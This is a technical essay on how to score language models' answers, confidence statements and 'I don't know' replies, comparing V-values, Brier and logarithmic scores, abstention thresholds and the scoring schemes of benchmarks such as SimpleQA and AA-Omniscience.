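The credences must also add up to 1. In Levinstein's urn example, V-values correctly rank the sensible person, who has a credence of 1/3 in each colour, above the person who is sure that no ball will come out and has a credence of 0 in each. Plain distance failed to do this. Yet someone with a credence of 1 in all three colours would get a perfect V-value whichever ball came out, because the calculation leaves out the false answers. A grader would have to rule out such credences before using V-values on a language model.

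### When does evidence raise V-value?

Goldman thought V-values could also support Bayesian inference, the practice of revising credences by Bayes' theorem. A believer who learns some evidence should multiply their odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Goldman and Shaked published a theorem in 1991 which says that this tends to bring people closer to the truth. Watson and Floridi (2016), in *Crowdsourced science*, state it with three conditions:

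- The evidence is relevant, meaning that it changes the probability of the hypothesis.
- The believer's starting credence is neither 0 nor 1, and the likelihood ratio is not 1.
- The believer's starting credence equals the true probability of the hypothesis, and their likelihood ratio is the true one.

If all three hold, the expected change in V-value is positive. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in each answer to a yes/no question and consults a source that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. By Bayes' theorem, their credence in the source's answer rises to 0.8. Their expected V-value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

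In general, a believer with an accurate credence *p* has an expected V-value of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². After the evidence arrives, their credence becomes *q*, which depends on what they learn but averages *p*. Because the curve *q*² + (1 − *q*)² is convex, its average over the possible values of *q* is higher than its value at *p* (Jensen's inequality). The expected gain is twice the variance of *q*, so evidence that moves credence further raises the expected V-value more.

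The condition on the starting credence is stronger than necessary. Suppose someone has a credence of only 0.1 in the truth and consults the same source. With probability 0.8, the source gives the right answer and their credence in the truth rises to 0.31; otherwise it falls to 0.03. Their expected V-value therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The likelihood ratio matters more. If the source is right only 20% of the time but the believer thinks it is right 80% of the time, their expected V-value falls from 0.5 to 0.32 when they start with a credence of 0.5.

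Watson and Floridi concede that the theorem is rather trivial in most applications, because people seldom know these probabilities precisely. They think it is useful for Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classified galaxies from telescope images. An average of 38 volunteers looked at each galaxy, and researchers could estimate and correct their biases, such as a tendency to see too many anticlockwise spirals. Even poor classifications can bring an astronomer who knows how unreliable they are closer to the truth. The same should hold for someone who consults a language model and knows its error rate.

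However, the theorem shows only that Bayesian updating beats ignoring the evidence, not that it is the best policy. Someone who hears the 80% reliable source and becomes certain it is right has an expected V-value of 0.80, against 0.68 for the Bayesian. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the Bayesian first at 0.16, followed by the person who becomes certain at 0.20 and the person who ignores the source at 0.25. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Bayesian inference to overreaction, because V-values favour overreaction.

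### Simulated communities

Goldman doubted that anyone could easily work out the V-value of a practice, since this means predicting how it would perform in situations that have never arisen. Olsson and Staffan Angere wrote a computer simulation called Laputa to calculate V-values. Olsson has said he aimed to combine Goldman's theory with the Hegselmann–Krause model, an earlier simulation of how groups inquire together.

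Laputa represents a community as a network of inquirers who all want to know whether a proposition *p* is true. Each inquirer has a starting credence in *p*, a level of reliability as an investigator, and a degree of trust in themselves and in others. At each step they may investigate, send a message or listen to one. They send a message only when their credence passes a threshold, such as 0.9. The program then updates their credences and trust by Bayesian rules. The V-value of a run is the rise in the group's average credence in the truth, and the V-value of a practice is the average over many randomly generated networks that follow it.

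Some results served as checks. The V-value was zero when no inquirer could investigate better than chance or when reliable inquirers gave their own findings no weight, and it rose as inquirers became more reliable. Olsson then compared truth-telling (asserting what one is at least 90% sure of) with lying (asserting what one gives a credence below 0.1). After 100 steps, truth-telling had a V-value of 0.292 (±0.016) and lying 0.098 (±0.010), out of a possible 0.5. Lying had a positive value because listeners gradually learned to distrust the liars and treat each lie as evidence for the opposite. This requires liars to be consistent and listeners to have time to detect the lying.

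An exception that Olsson mentions shows how overconfidence can raise the score. A group that leans towards some view tends to become more extreme through discussion, even if nobody has new evidence. The discussion gets a positive V-value if the view is true and a negative one if it is false, so groups whose leanings are right more often than wrong will gain on average. Like Bold, they improve their score by becoming certain of views that are only modestly more likely to be true than false.

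Laputa assumes that a practice works equally well whichever answer is true. This isn't so for a friend who always predicts rain, who is perfectly reliable on wet days and useless on dry ones. For such cases, Olsson proposes calculating a V-value for each possible answer and averaging them, weighted by each answer's probability. He mentions Parkinson's disease, which affects about 1% of elderly people. On his formula, a "test" that convinced every elderly person they were healthy would give an average V-value of 0.99, while telling them honestly that their risk is 1% would give 0.9802. The test scores higher even though it would stop every patient from seeking treatment.

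Fallis's weights don't help if they depend only on the topic, since everyone is asking the same question. The same problem would affect a yes/no benchmark on which 80% of the answers are "yes", because a model that always said "yes" with certainty would match Bold's score of 0.80.

### Is an improper measure a mistake?

Goldman could fairly reply that propriety doesn't matter if the scores only describe how much credence people give to true answers. Mary doesn't choose her credence to please whoever is scoring her, so she has no reason to exaggerate. This defence doesn't cover a model that its developers train to maximize the score. It also doesn't cover comparisons between practices, since some practices make people more certain than their evidence supports.

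A better argument for linear measures is that they can give credit for near misses. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, considers people with different views about the number of planets in the solar system. Someone who is sure there are seven seems closer to the truth than someone who is sure there is one, but both have a credence of 0 in "eight", so both get a basic V-value of 0. One solution is to ask whether there are at least two planets, at least three, and so on up to eight, and score each answer. With a linear penalty of 1 minus the credence in each true answer, the total penalty is the average distance between the truth and the numbers a person considers possible, weighted by their credences. It is 1 for the person who says seven and 7 for the person who says one.

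Schoenfield shows that when two people give the truth the same credence, this linear measure always favours the one whose remaining credence lies closer to the truth. No weighted Brier score always does this, because the Brier score also depends on how evenly people spread their credence among false answers. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain there are four, and another is split equally between two and four. Both are off by one, so the linear measure gives each a score of 1. A Brier score on the same kind of questions penalises the first person 1 and the second 0.5, because it favours hedging. Schoenfield defends this preference for hedging with Levinstein's threshold argument, which says that expected losses grow with the square of the credence in a falsehood, so two moderate errors lead to smaller expected losses than one large one.

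The linear measure also encourages people to give credence to answers they know are wrong. In another of Schoenfield's examples, someone's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in eight planets and 0.1 in one planet, and rules out every other number. By that person's own estimate, the expected penalty is 1.26, but it would fall to 0.78 if they moved the 0.1 from one planet to seven. Schoenfield's main result is that proper measures can also reward near misses if they give more weight to questions such as "at least six?", so an improper measure isn't needed for that.

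Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, doubt that accuracy alone can rule out improper measures. Teachers who all care about right answers still use different marking schemes, depending on whether they want to encourage guessing or caution. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that there is the same freedom in choosing how to score credences. They replace the square in the Brier penalty with another power. If someone's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the best credence to report is about 0.84 with a power of 3/2 and about 0.60 with a power of 3. Each of these rules gives omniscience the best score, and each gives a better score whenever someone's credence in a truth rises. With a power of 1, the penalty is 1 minus the V-value, and the best report is 1.

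Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also give a case where intuition seems to go against the Brier score. Two weather channels forecast three events, all of which happen. The first gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while the second gives 1, 1 and 0.1. The total Brier penalty is 0.77 for the first channel and 0.81 for the second, yet Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would watch the second. The second channel also has the higher average V-value, 0.7 against 0.5. The case is weaker than it looks, because viewers who stayed home because of the 10% forecast might not prefer the second channel after the third event happened.

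Daoust and Côté-Bouchard mainly argue against holding both that only strictly proper measures are legitimate and that accuracy is the only thing worth having in a belief. Joyce defends propriety by arguing that rational people shouldn't expect some other set of credences to be more accurate than their own. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that this adds coherence, or trust in oneself, as a second goal. Pettigrew appeals to calibration, which they say is also a separate goal, because a perfectly calibrated person can be less accurate than a badly calibrated one, as in Joyce's four-proposition example.

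These replies are persuasive against someone who values only accuracy, but a person grading language models can also want stated confidence to be usable, and choose a proper scoring rule for that reason.

Levinstein's practical defence of proper rules, which considers people who act once their confidence passes some threshold, is harder to answer. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard point to cases where accuracy has no practical use. Someone with ten seconds to live has no use for knowing whether Muir Woods has an even number of giant sequoias, and a very sick woman would take comfort from an unrealistic belief that she will survive. Such cases are possible, but people who ask a model a question usually want an answer they can rely on.

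Levinstein's approach also shows why V-values are a poor guide for such people. When a model's confidence rises just past 0.8, only readers with a threshold of 0.8 change their behaviour. For them, acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as ignoring a right one. The V-value gives the two errors equal weight, which is correct only for readers with a threshold of 0.5, so no mixture of readers with different thresholds would produce it.

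## What should a model score for saying "I don't know"?

The Brier score and the V-value both require a number from the model, and "I don't know" doesn't include one. A grader can drop the question from the average, fill in a default credence, or give abstention a fixed payoff. The choice matters most for Selective, which answers only five of the ten questions, and for Silent, which answers none.

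| Model | Brier score, unanswered questions dropped | Brier score, 0.5 filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Selective | 0 | 0.125 |
| Hedger | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Bold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Silent | none | 0.25 |

If the grader drops unanswered questions, Selective has a perfect score and Silent has no score, because it has no answers to average. A model that answered one question with certainty, got it right and skipped the other nine would tie with Selective. Ravikumar warns that a model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so calibration figures are strictly comparable only at equal answer rates. Answer rates often differ widely. Among eight models tested in 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share left unanswered ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. Ravikumar would still report a proper score on the attempted answers,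 but only to check stated confidence, and would rank the models by a separate score.

Counting "I don't know" as a confidence of 0.5 gives Silent a Brier score of 0.25 and puts Selective just behind Sorter. On a yes/no question, 0.5 is the natural default because it favours neither answer, and Goldman assigns 0.5 to withholding judgment for the same reason. Open questions have no such default, because a grader would first have to decide how many answers are possible. Treating silence as an answer with 0% confidence avoids that decision but earns a perfect Brier score, just as "Vienna, 0%" does.

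A default score for silence also implicitly sets how heavily errors count. Suppose a model can only answer with certainty or stay silent, and its answer has probability *p* of being correct. Its expected Brier penalty is 1 − *p* if it answers and 0.25 if it doesn't, so it should answer only when *p* is above 0.75. If the model can state its confidence, its expected penalty for an honest answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.25, so it has no reason to stay silent.

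### The price of an error

A fixed payoff makes the price explicit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 0 when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *p\**. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 1/2, 2 points give 2/3, 9 points give 0.9 and 99 points give 0.99. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Ravikumar traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that may reject an input.

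At *k* = 1, Bold scores 8 − 2 = 6 and Selective scores 5. At *k* = 2, Bold scores 8 − 4 = 4 and Selective still scores 5. They tie at *k* = 1.5, where the threshold is 0.6. Bold's five extra answers are right 60% of the time, so giving them raises its score only if the threshold is below 0.6. Hedger and Sorter score the same as Bold because the points don't depend on stated confidence.

The threshold is all that matters for the ranking. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and half a point for "I don't know" may look kinder than one that subtracts a point for errors, but the two are equivalent. Adding 1 to each payoff in the second test and halving the result gives the first. Bold now gets 8, Selective 7.5 and Silent 5, in the same order as before. If the payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers are *c*, *w* and *a*, the threshold is

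*p\** = (*a* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*),

and Ravikumar points out that any two sets of payoffs with the same threshold rank models identically.

One convenient scale gives a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and an abstention 0, where *t* is the threshold. An answer is then worth its outcome (1 or 0) minus the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use this scale and show that a model's average payoff per question is

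answer rate × (1 − selective risk − *t*),

where selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, Bold gets 1 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.5) = 0.30 and Selective gets 0.5 × (1 − 0 − 0.5) = 0.25. The formula also shows when a model is worth consulting at all. It beats Silent only if its success rate on attempted questions is above the threshold.

Ravikumar rescored the eight SimpleQA results from 2024 with *k* = 1, so that each error lost a point, and every model fell below zero. OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate on attempted questions but got only 47.0% of them right, so a user who needed better than even odds would have done better with a model that never answered. GPT-4o came second by the share of all questions answered correctly but sixth under this penalty, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only a quarter of the questions. When each error lost 2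 points, o1-preview dropped from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which left 75% of the questions unanswered, took first place. These models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

Chow's rule sets the threshold for answering, but the model still has to estimate *p*, its probability of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time but estimates *p* at 0.9 will answer when the threshold is 0.8 and lose points.

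### Believing truth and avoiding error

Philosophers reached the same threshold through a debate about religious belief. W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in "The Will to Believe" that people have two separate intellectual duties, to believe truth and to avoid error. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

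Pettigrew (2015), in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, expresses the two duties as numbers. A true belief is worth *R*, a false one is worth −*W*, and suspending judgment is worth 0. To maximize expected value, someone should believe a proposition when its probability is at least *W*/(*R* + *W*). If *R* is 1 and *W* is 2, belief in God requires a probability of at least 2/3, which is also the threshold for answering a quiz question when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. Clifford's position corresponds to a very large *W*, while James thought we could be less nervous about error.

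*James's Epistemology and the Will to Believe* (2011) interprets James as holding that Clifford's principle applies in some circumstances and not in others. He did not propose one ratio for every question, and scores for language models should not use one either. A medical question calls for a much higher *k* than a trivia question, so a benchmark that applies one penalty to both will suit at most one of them.

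Isaac Levi developed an earlier version of this approach in 1967. He also gave weight to how informative a belief is, so a precise answer with some risk of error can be worth more than a vague answer that is almost certainly true. Chow's rule has only three scores and doesn't make this distinction, so "an American director" earns the same point as "David Fincher" if the grader accepts both.

Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She believes every claim in her carefully researched book, but she also expects some of them to be wrong because other books on the subject have contained errors. Siscoe, in *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, explains that the payoffs allow this because they add up claim by claim, so each belief only has to pass the threshold on its own. With a threshold of 0.9 and a fair lottery of 1,000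 tickets, a person should believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. Likewise, a model can follow Chow's rule perfectly and still give a set of answers that cannot all be true.

Easwaran treats beliefs as fundamental and probabilities as a mathematical device for describing sets of beliefs that do well on these payoffs. This approach is attractive for language models because it doesn't require finding a number inside the network. If a model answers a question when an error loses 1 point but abstains when an error loses 3, a grader can describe it as having a credence between 0.5 and 0.75. The description is useful only if the model responds to the payoffs consistently.

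Pettigrew's paper gives another reason for caution about inferring a model's credence from its decision to answer. A person's attitude to risk may affect how they choose as well as how they value the outcomes. He considers the Hurwicz criterion, which ignores probabilities and ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −*k*, silence scores 0, and the best case has weight λ, then answering beats silence when λ − *k*(1 − λ) > 0, or λ > *k*/(1 + *k*). This is Chow's formula with optimism, measured by λ, in place of probability. In one of Pettigrew's examples, with nine rival hypotheses and a threshold of 3/4, someone whose λ is above 3/4 must believe one of the hypotheses whatever the evidence. A model that answers when errors lose 3 points may therefore have a credence above 0.75, or its training may have led it to answer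 at a lower credence.

Siscoe reports Kevin Dorst's argument that *W* must be larger than *R*. Believing both a proposition and its negation is worth *R* − *W*, and suspending judgment is worth 0, so if *W* were not larger, contradicting oneself would be at least as good as suspending judgment. Florian Steinberger and Mattias Skipper object that this uses our prior conviction that contradictions are irrational to decide how accurate they are, when accuracy was supposed to explain why they are irrational.

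Test designers can use Dorst's point without settling that dispute. A coin flip on a yes/no question scores (1 − *k*)/2 on average, so any penalty *k* below 1 rewards a model for guessing at random. With four options, the same is true of any penalty below 1/3. These figures are the minimum penalties for multiple-choice tests. How much higher the penalty should be depends on what a wrong answer would do to the person who relied on it.

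### Comparing models without choosing a price

Researchers who don't want to choose a score for "I don't know" often report a curve of selective risk against answer rate. They rank a model's answers by confidence, keep only those above some cut-off, and record the answer rate and the risk. Lowering the cut-off adds answers, usually less reliable ones, and traces out the curve.

With a cut-off between 0.6 and 1, Sorter gives only its five certain answers, so its answer rate is 50% and its risk is 0. With a lower cut-off, its answer rate rises to 100% and its risk to 20%. Hedger states the same confidence every time, so its curve is flat. If it answered a random half of the questions, its expected risk would still be 20%. Bold has the same flat curve, and Selective has only one point, a risk of 0 at an answer rate of 50%.

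The fairest comparison is usually at equal answer rates. At 50%, Sorter and Selective make no errors, while Bold and Hedger are expected to get one in five answers wrong. At 100%, Sorter, Bold and Hedger have the same error rate, and Selective's is unknown unless it is made to answer every question. Some researchers instead fix the risk and compare answer rates. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) did this for models that answer questions about images. The best models were right more than 70% of the time, but when their own output probabilities were used to decide which questions to skip, they had to skip more than 92% of the questions to keep the risk at 1%. In one case, adding a component that learned to predict whether an answer was correct raised the answer rate from 6.8% to 15.6%.

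The area under the curve is the average risk over all answer rates. It is about 0.06 for Sorter and 0.20 for both Bold and Hedger. But this average gives the risk at a 10% answer rate as much weight as the risk at a 90% answer rate, and few users have a reason to weight them equally.

A bigger limitation is that the curve depends only on the order of a model's confidence levels. Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling, a popular method of adjusting confidence, because it doesn't change the order and so doesn't affect the curve. If Sorter stated 99% and 98% instead of 100% and 60%, its curve would be the same, but a user who wanted at least 90% reliability would now accept all ten answers, two of them wrong. The curve therefore shows how well a model could abstain if someone chose the right cut-off for it, but not whether it abstains well on its own.

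To test that directly, the grader picks a threshold *t*, counts each answer as withheld if its stated confidence is below *t*, calculates the payoff, and repeats this for other values of *t*. Each figure in the table below is the average payoff per question, on the scale of outcome minus threshold.

| Model | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
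| Hedger | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Selective | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model beats Sorter at any threshold, so a grader can prefer it without deciding how bad errors are. Hedger is never worse than Bold, and it does better above 0.8 because cautious readers can tell from its stated confidence that they should ignore it. Choosing between Hedger and Selective does depend on how bad errors are, since Hedger is ahead below 0.6 and Selective is ahead above it.

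Real comparisons are sometimes as clear-cut as Sorter's. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which answers from an open model, Qwen3-14B, to release, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own recalibrated confidence. They tested both on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On average, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with a selective risk of 14.5%, while the filter answered 20.2% with a selective risk of 23.0%. The selector therefore answered about 26% of all questions correctly and 4.5% wrongly, compared with about 16% and 4.6% for the filter. On these totals, the selector wins under any scoring rule that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the selector again beat the filter but scored below zero, which is what a model that never answers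 would score, so comparing it only with the filter would have made the result look like a success.

A sweep doesn't require the model to state its confidence. If a benchmark records only right, wrong and withheld answers, the grader can recalculate the total at every threshold, as Ravikumar did with SimpleQA. Ravikumar notes that this rescores a fixed set of replies and doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had been told the penalty for wrong answers. For example, Selective's row assumes the same five withheld answers at *t* = 0.25, where answering those questions would have earned a higher score.

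### Averaging over every price

A threshold sweep produces a score at each threshold, but a leaderboard requires a single number. The simplest summary is the average payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which is closely related to the Brier score.

Take an answer with stated confidence *q*, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Readers with thresholds below *q* act on the answer and get *y* − *t*. Readers with higher thresholds ignore it and get 0. The average payoff is the integral of *y* − *t* from 0 to *q*:

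*qy* − *q*²/2 = ½[*y* − (*q* − *y*)²].

The two sides are equal because *y*² = *y* when *y* is 0 or 1. The expression in brackets is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same score from payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 2*t* − 1 for a withheld answer. Their payoffs are twice as far apart as the ones used here, so the ½ disappears. The result is also the training reward Damani and colleagues proposed, and the derivation shows why correctness and the Brier penalty should have equal weight in it.

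The same calculation shows that the Brier score leaves out how much readers gain from an answer. The payoff here is *y*(1 − *t*) minus the reader's loss in Levinstein's threshold argument, and that loss averages to half the Brier penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of models that are told how a test will score them, also notes that at a given threshold, the payoff differs from the basic losses that make up proper scoring rules only in its scale and in a term that depends on correctness alone. A Brier score therefore measures how far readers fall short of the best use of the answer they received. For "Vienna, 0%", that shortfall is zero, because the best use of a wrong answer is to ignore it. The combined score measures what readers gain from the answer, which is also zero here.

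Saying "I don't know" scores 0 because no reader acts on it. The formula represents this by setting both *y* and *q* to 0, where *q* is always the model's confidence in the answer it gives. This is different from having a credence of 0 in an answer. A model with a credence of 0 in "yes" is certain of "no", and if it answers "no" with full confidence and is right, it earns the highest possible score of ½.

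If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected score is *qp* − *q*²/2. This is highest at *q* = *p*, so honest confidence scores best. The maximum, *p*²/2, rises with *p*, so a model whose answers are more likely to be right scores higher, and a model gains nothing by giving an answer that has no chance of being right.

Overconfidence can push the score below the zero earned by silence. The expected score is *q*(*p* − *q*/2), where *q* is the stated confidence and *p* is the true success rate, so it is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true success rate. A model that says "90%" and is right 40% of the time averages −0.045. An honest model, whose stated confidence equals its true success rate, averages *p*²/2, which is never negative, so it never gains by saying nothing. If stating a confidence has no other drawback,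 a good way to answer a hard question is to guess and state a low confidence.

Changing the weights breaks one of these properties. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875, or −0.125. A model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong at 0% confidence, which scores 0. Equal weighting gives the Brier penalty the most weight it can have without making a more likely answer score lower, on average, than a less likely one.

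### Which prices to average over

Averaging replaces one decision about the price of errors with another, about how common each price is. The consequences can be large even for ten questions and five models:

| Model | Average over *t* from 0 to 1 | Average over *t* from 0.5 to 1 | Average over *t* from 0 to 1, right answers always worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Hedger | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
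| Bold | 0.30 | 0.05 | −∞ |
| Selective | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the first column are correct minus Brier, divided by two. Selective ranks fourth on this score, whereas filling in a credence of 0.5 put it second. The two methods disagree because of readers with thresholds below 0.5. On a yes/no question, these readers would act on a coin flip, so the combined score gives credit for guessing. A model that has no information and answers "yes, 50%" has an expected score of 0.125, while a model that answers "I don't know" gets 0.

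Leaving out those thresholds gives the second column, which is exactly 0.25 minus the Brier score with 0.5 filled in. More generally, the integral of *y* − *t* from a starting point *d* up to *q* is

½[(*d* − *y*)² − (*q* − *y*)²],

or half the improvement in Brier score over someone who always states confidence *d*. Filling in a default credence and averaging a fixed payoff are therefore the same method with different starting points. The correct-minus-Brier score has a default of 0, which suits open questions, since a random guess at the director of a film is almost never right. For yes/no questions 0.5 is the better starting point, because any model can get half of them right without knowing anything.

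The third column uses the original payoffs, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). These are the earlier payoffs divided by 1 − *t*, so they rank the models in the same order at any single threshold. But the division magnifies the results at high thresholds, which changes the average across thresholds. An answer with confidence *q* now earns *q* if it is right and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. This score is also strictly proper, but the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. Bold's two confident errors put it below Silent, and Selective overtakes Hedger. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports results on both scales where the choice of scale affects the interpretation.

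Neither scale is the correct one. If a right answer is always worth 1, a cautious reader has far more at stake than a casual one, which may be true of a patient compared with someone playing a quiz. On the outcome-minus-threshold scale, the difference between a right answer and a wrong one is constant, so every reader has the same total at stake.

A grader can also keep the scale and change how often each threshold occurs. Wu and colleagues try giving most of the weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, with a small margin cut off at each end, which produces a logarithmic score that stays finite. With 1% cut off at each end, an honest answer at 50% confidence earns 0.35 on average, compared with −0.19 when the grader gives a point for correctness and subtracts the ordinary logarithmic penalty. The cut-off removes the incentive to give a known falsehood in this case, and the score still penalizes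 near-certain errors much more steeply than the Brier version.

Because every such score is an average, the model with the better score may be worse for a particular user. Hedger beats Selective by 0.32 to 0.25 in the first column, but someone who needs 90% reliability gets nothing usable from Hedger and five correct answers from Selective. *Probability Contracts* (2026) found the same problem in experiments with language models. When two ways of asking a model for a probability give different numbers, *p* and *p′*, using their mean instead of picking one at random improves the expected Brier score by (*p* − *p′*)²/4, whatever the true probability. Yet in 3 of 20 combinations of model configuration and penalty for errors, the mean led to worse decisions than picking at random. In all three, deferring every time would have been better than either.

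A grader who knows how much errors harm the users should therefore score the model at the threshold that reflects that harm. A general leaderboard serves people with different thresholds, and the scores across all thresholds are more informative to them than any average. If the leaderboard needs a single number, correct minus Brier is a reasonable choice for open questions, as long as the designers state which thresholds it averages over and report the answer rate beside it.

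## How do current benchmarks combine correct answers, errors and abstentions?

The correct-minus-Brier score needs a stated confidence for every answer, but the main scores of the best-known factual benchmarks use counts of right, wrong and withheld answers instead. Any formula that combines those counts into a single number gives errors a weight, whether or not its designers intended to.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early benchmark, reported separate rates for truthful and informative answers, which avoided choosing how to combine them. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite popular misconceptions. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, and as informative if it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. "No comment" always counted as truthful, even if the model could have given the right answer, because Lin, Hilton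 and Evans saw no systematic way to tell what a model knows.

The best model in the main tests, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Most of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often it was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, so the more truthful versions were mainly replacing false answers with uninformative ones. Anyone looking only at the truthfulness rate could have mistaken this for a gain in knowledge.

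Two rates don't always determine which model is better, though. Larger models in these tests were generally less truthful but more informative than smaller ones.

### The F-score and guessing

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted a single number for SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short questions. An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The first ingredient is raw accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The second is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. A model can raise the first by guessing at everything and the second by answering only what it is surest of. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* withheld,

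F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole: a model always gains by guessing when its chance of being right is above 1/2. The incentive is in fact stronger. Let *N* be the number of questions and *A* the number attempted. The denominator is then *N* + *A*, so F = 2*c*/(*N* + *A*). One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether it succeeds or fails, and if it has probability *p* of being right, it adds 2*p* to the numerator on average. The expected score is now 2(*c* + *p*)/(*N* + *A* + 1), which is higher than before when

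*p* > *c*/(*N* + *A*) = F/2.

A model should therefore guess whenever its chance of being right exceeds half its current F-score. That threshold is never above 1/2, and for a weak model it is close to zero.

Claude 3 Haiku's SimpleQA results show how strongly the F-score can reward guessing. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model answered 51 correctly and 196 incorrectly, and left 753 unanswered. Its F-score was 102/1,247, or 8.2%, so any guess with more than a 4.1% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. If it had guessed on all 753 unanswered questions and got one in ten right, its F-score would have risen to 12.6%, and its wrong answers from 196 to about 874.

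Under Chow's rule, a threshold of F/2 corresponds to an error penalty of F/(2 − F), measured as a fraction of the credit for a right answer. The penalty is about 0.04 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.29 for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the test. This difference is hard to justify, since a false answer does a reader the same harm whichever model it comes from.

The table compares the F-score with a plain penalty of one point per error. Figures are percentages of all questions, except the F-score.

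| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | −13.6 |
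| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows Ravikumar's rescoring, described earlier, which ranks abstaining on every question first and GPT-4o sixth. The F-score ranks GPT-4o second. It also ranks GPT-4o mini above Claude 3 Haiku, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Ravikumar treats the three scores between −13.4 and −14.5 in the last column as a tie.

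Wei and colleagues also suggested a score with a fixed penalty, which avoids the loophole, but called the choice of penalty somewhat arbitrary. Later benchmarks have often kept the F-score. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), for example, adopts both the three grades and the F-score formula.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

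Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, took up the fixed penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

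100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the same one-point penalty for wrong answers, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.5. A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, scores zero, the same as an abstention.

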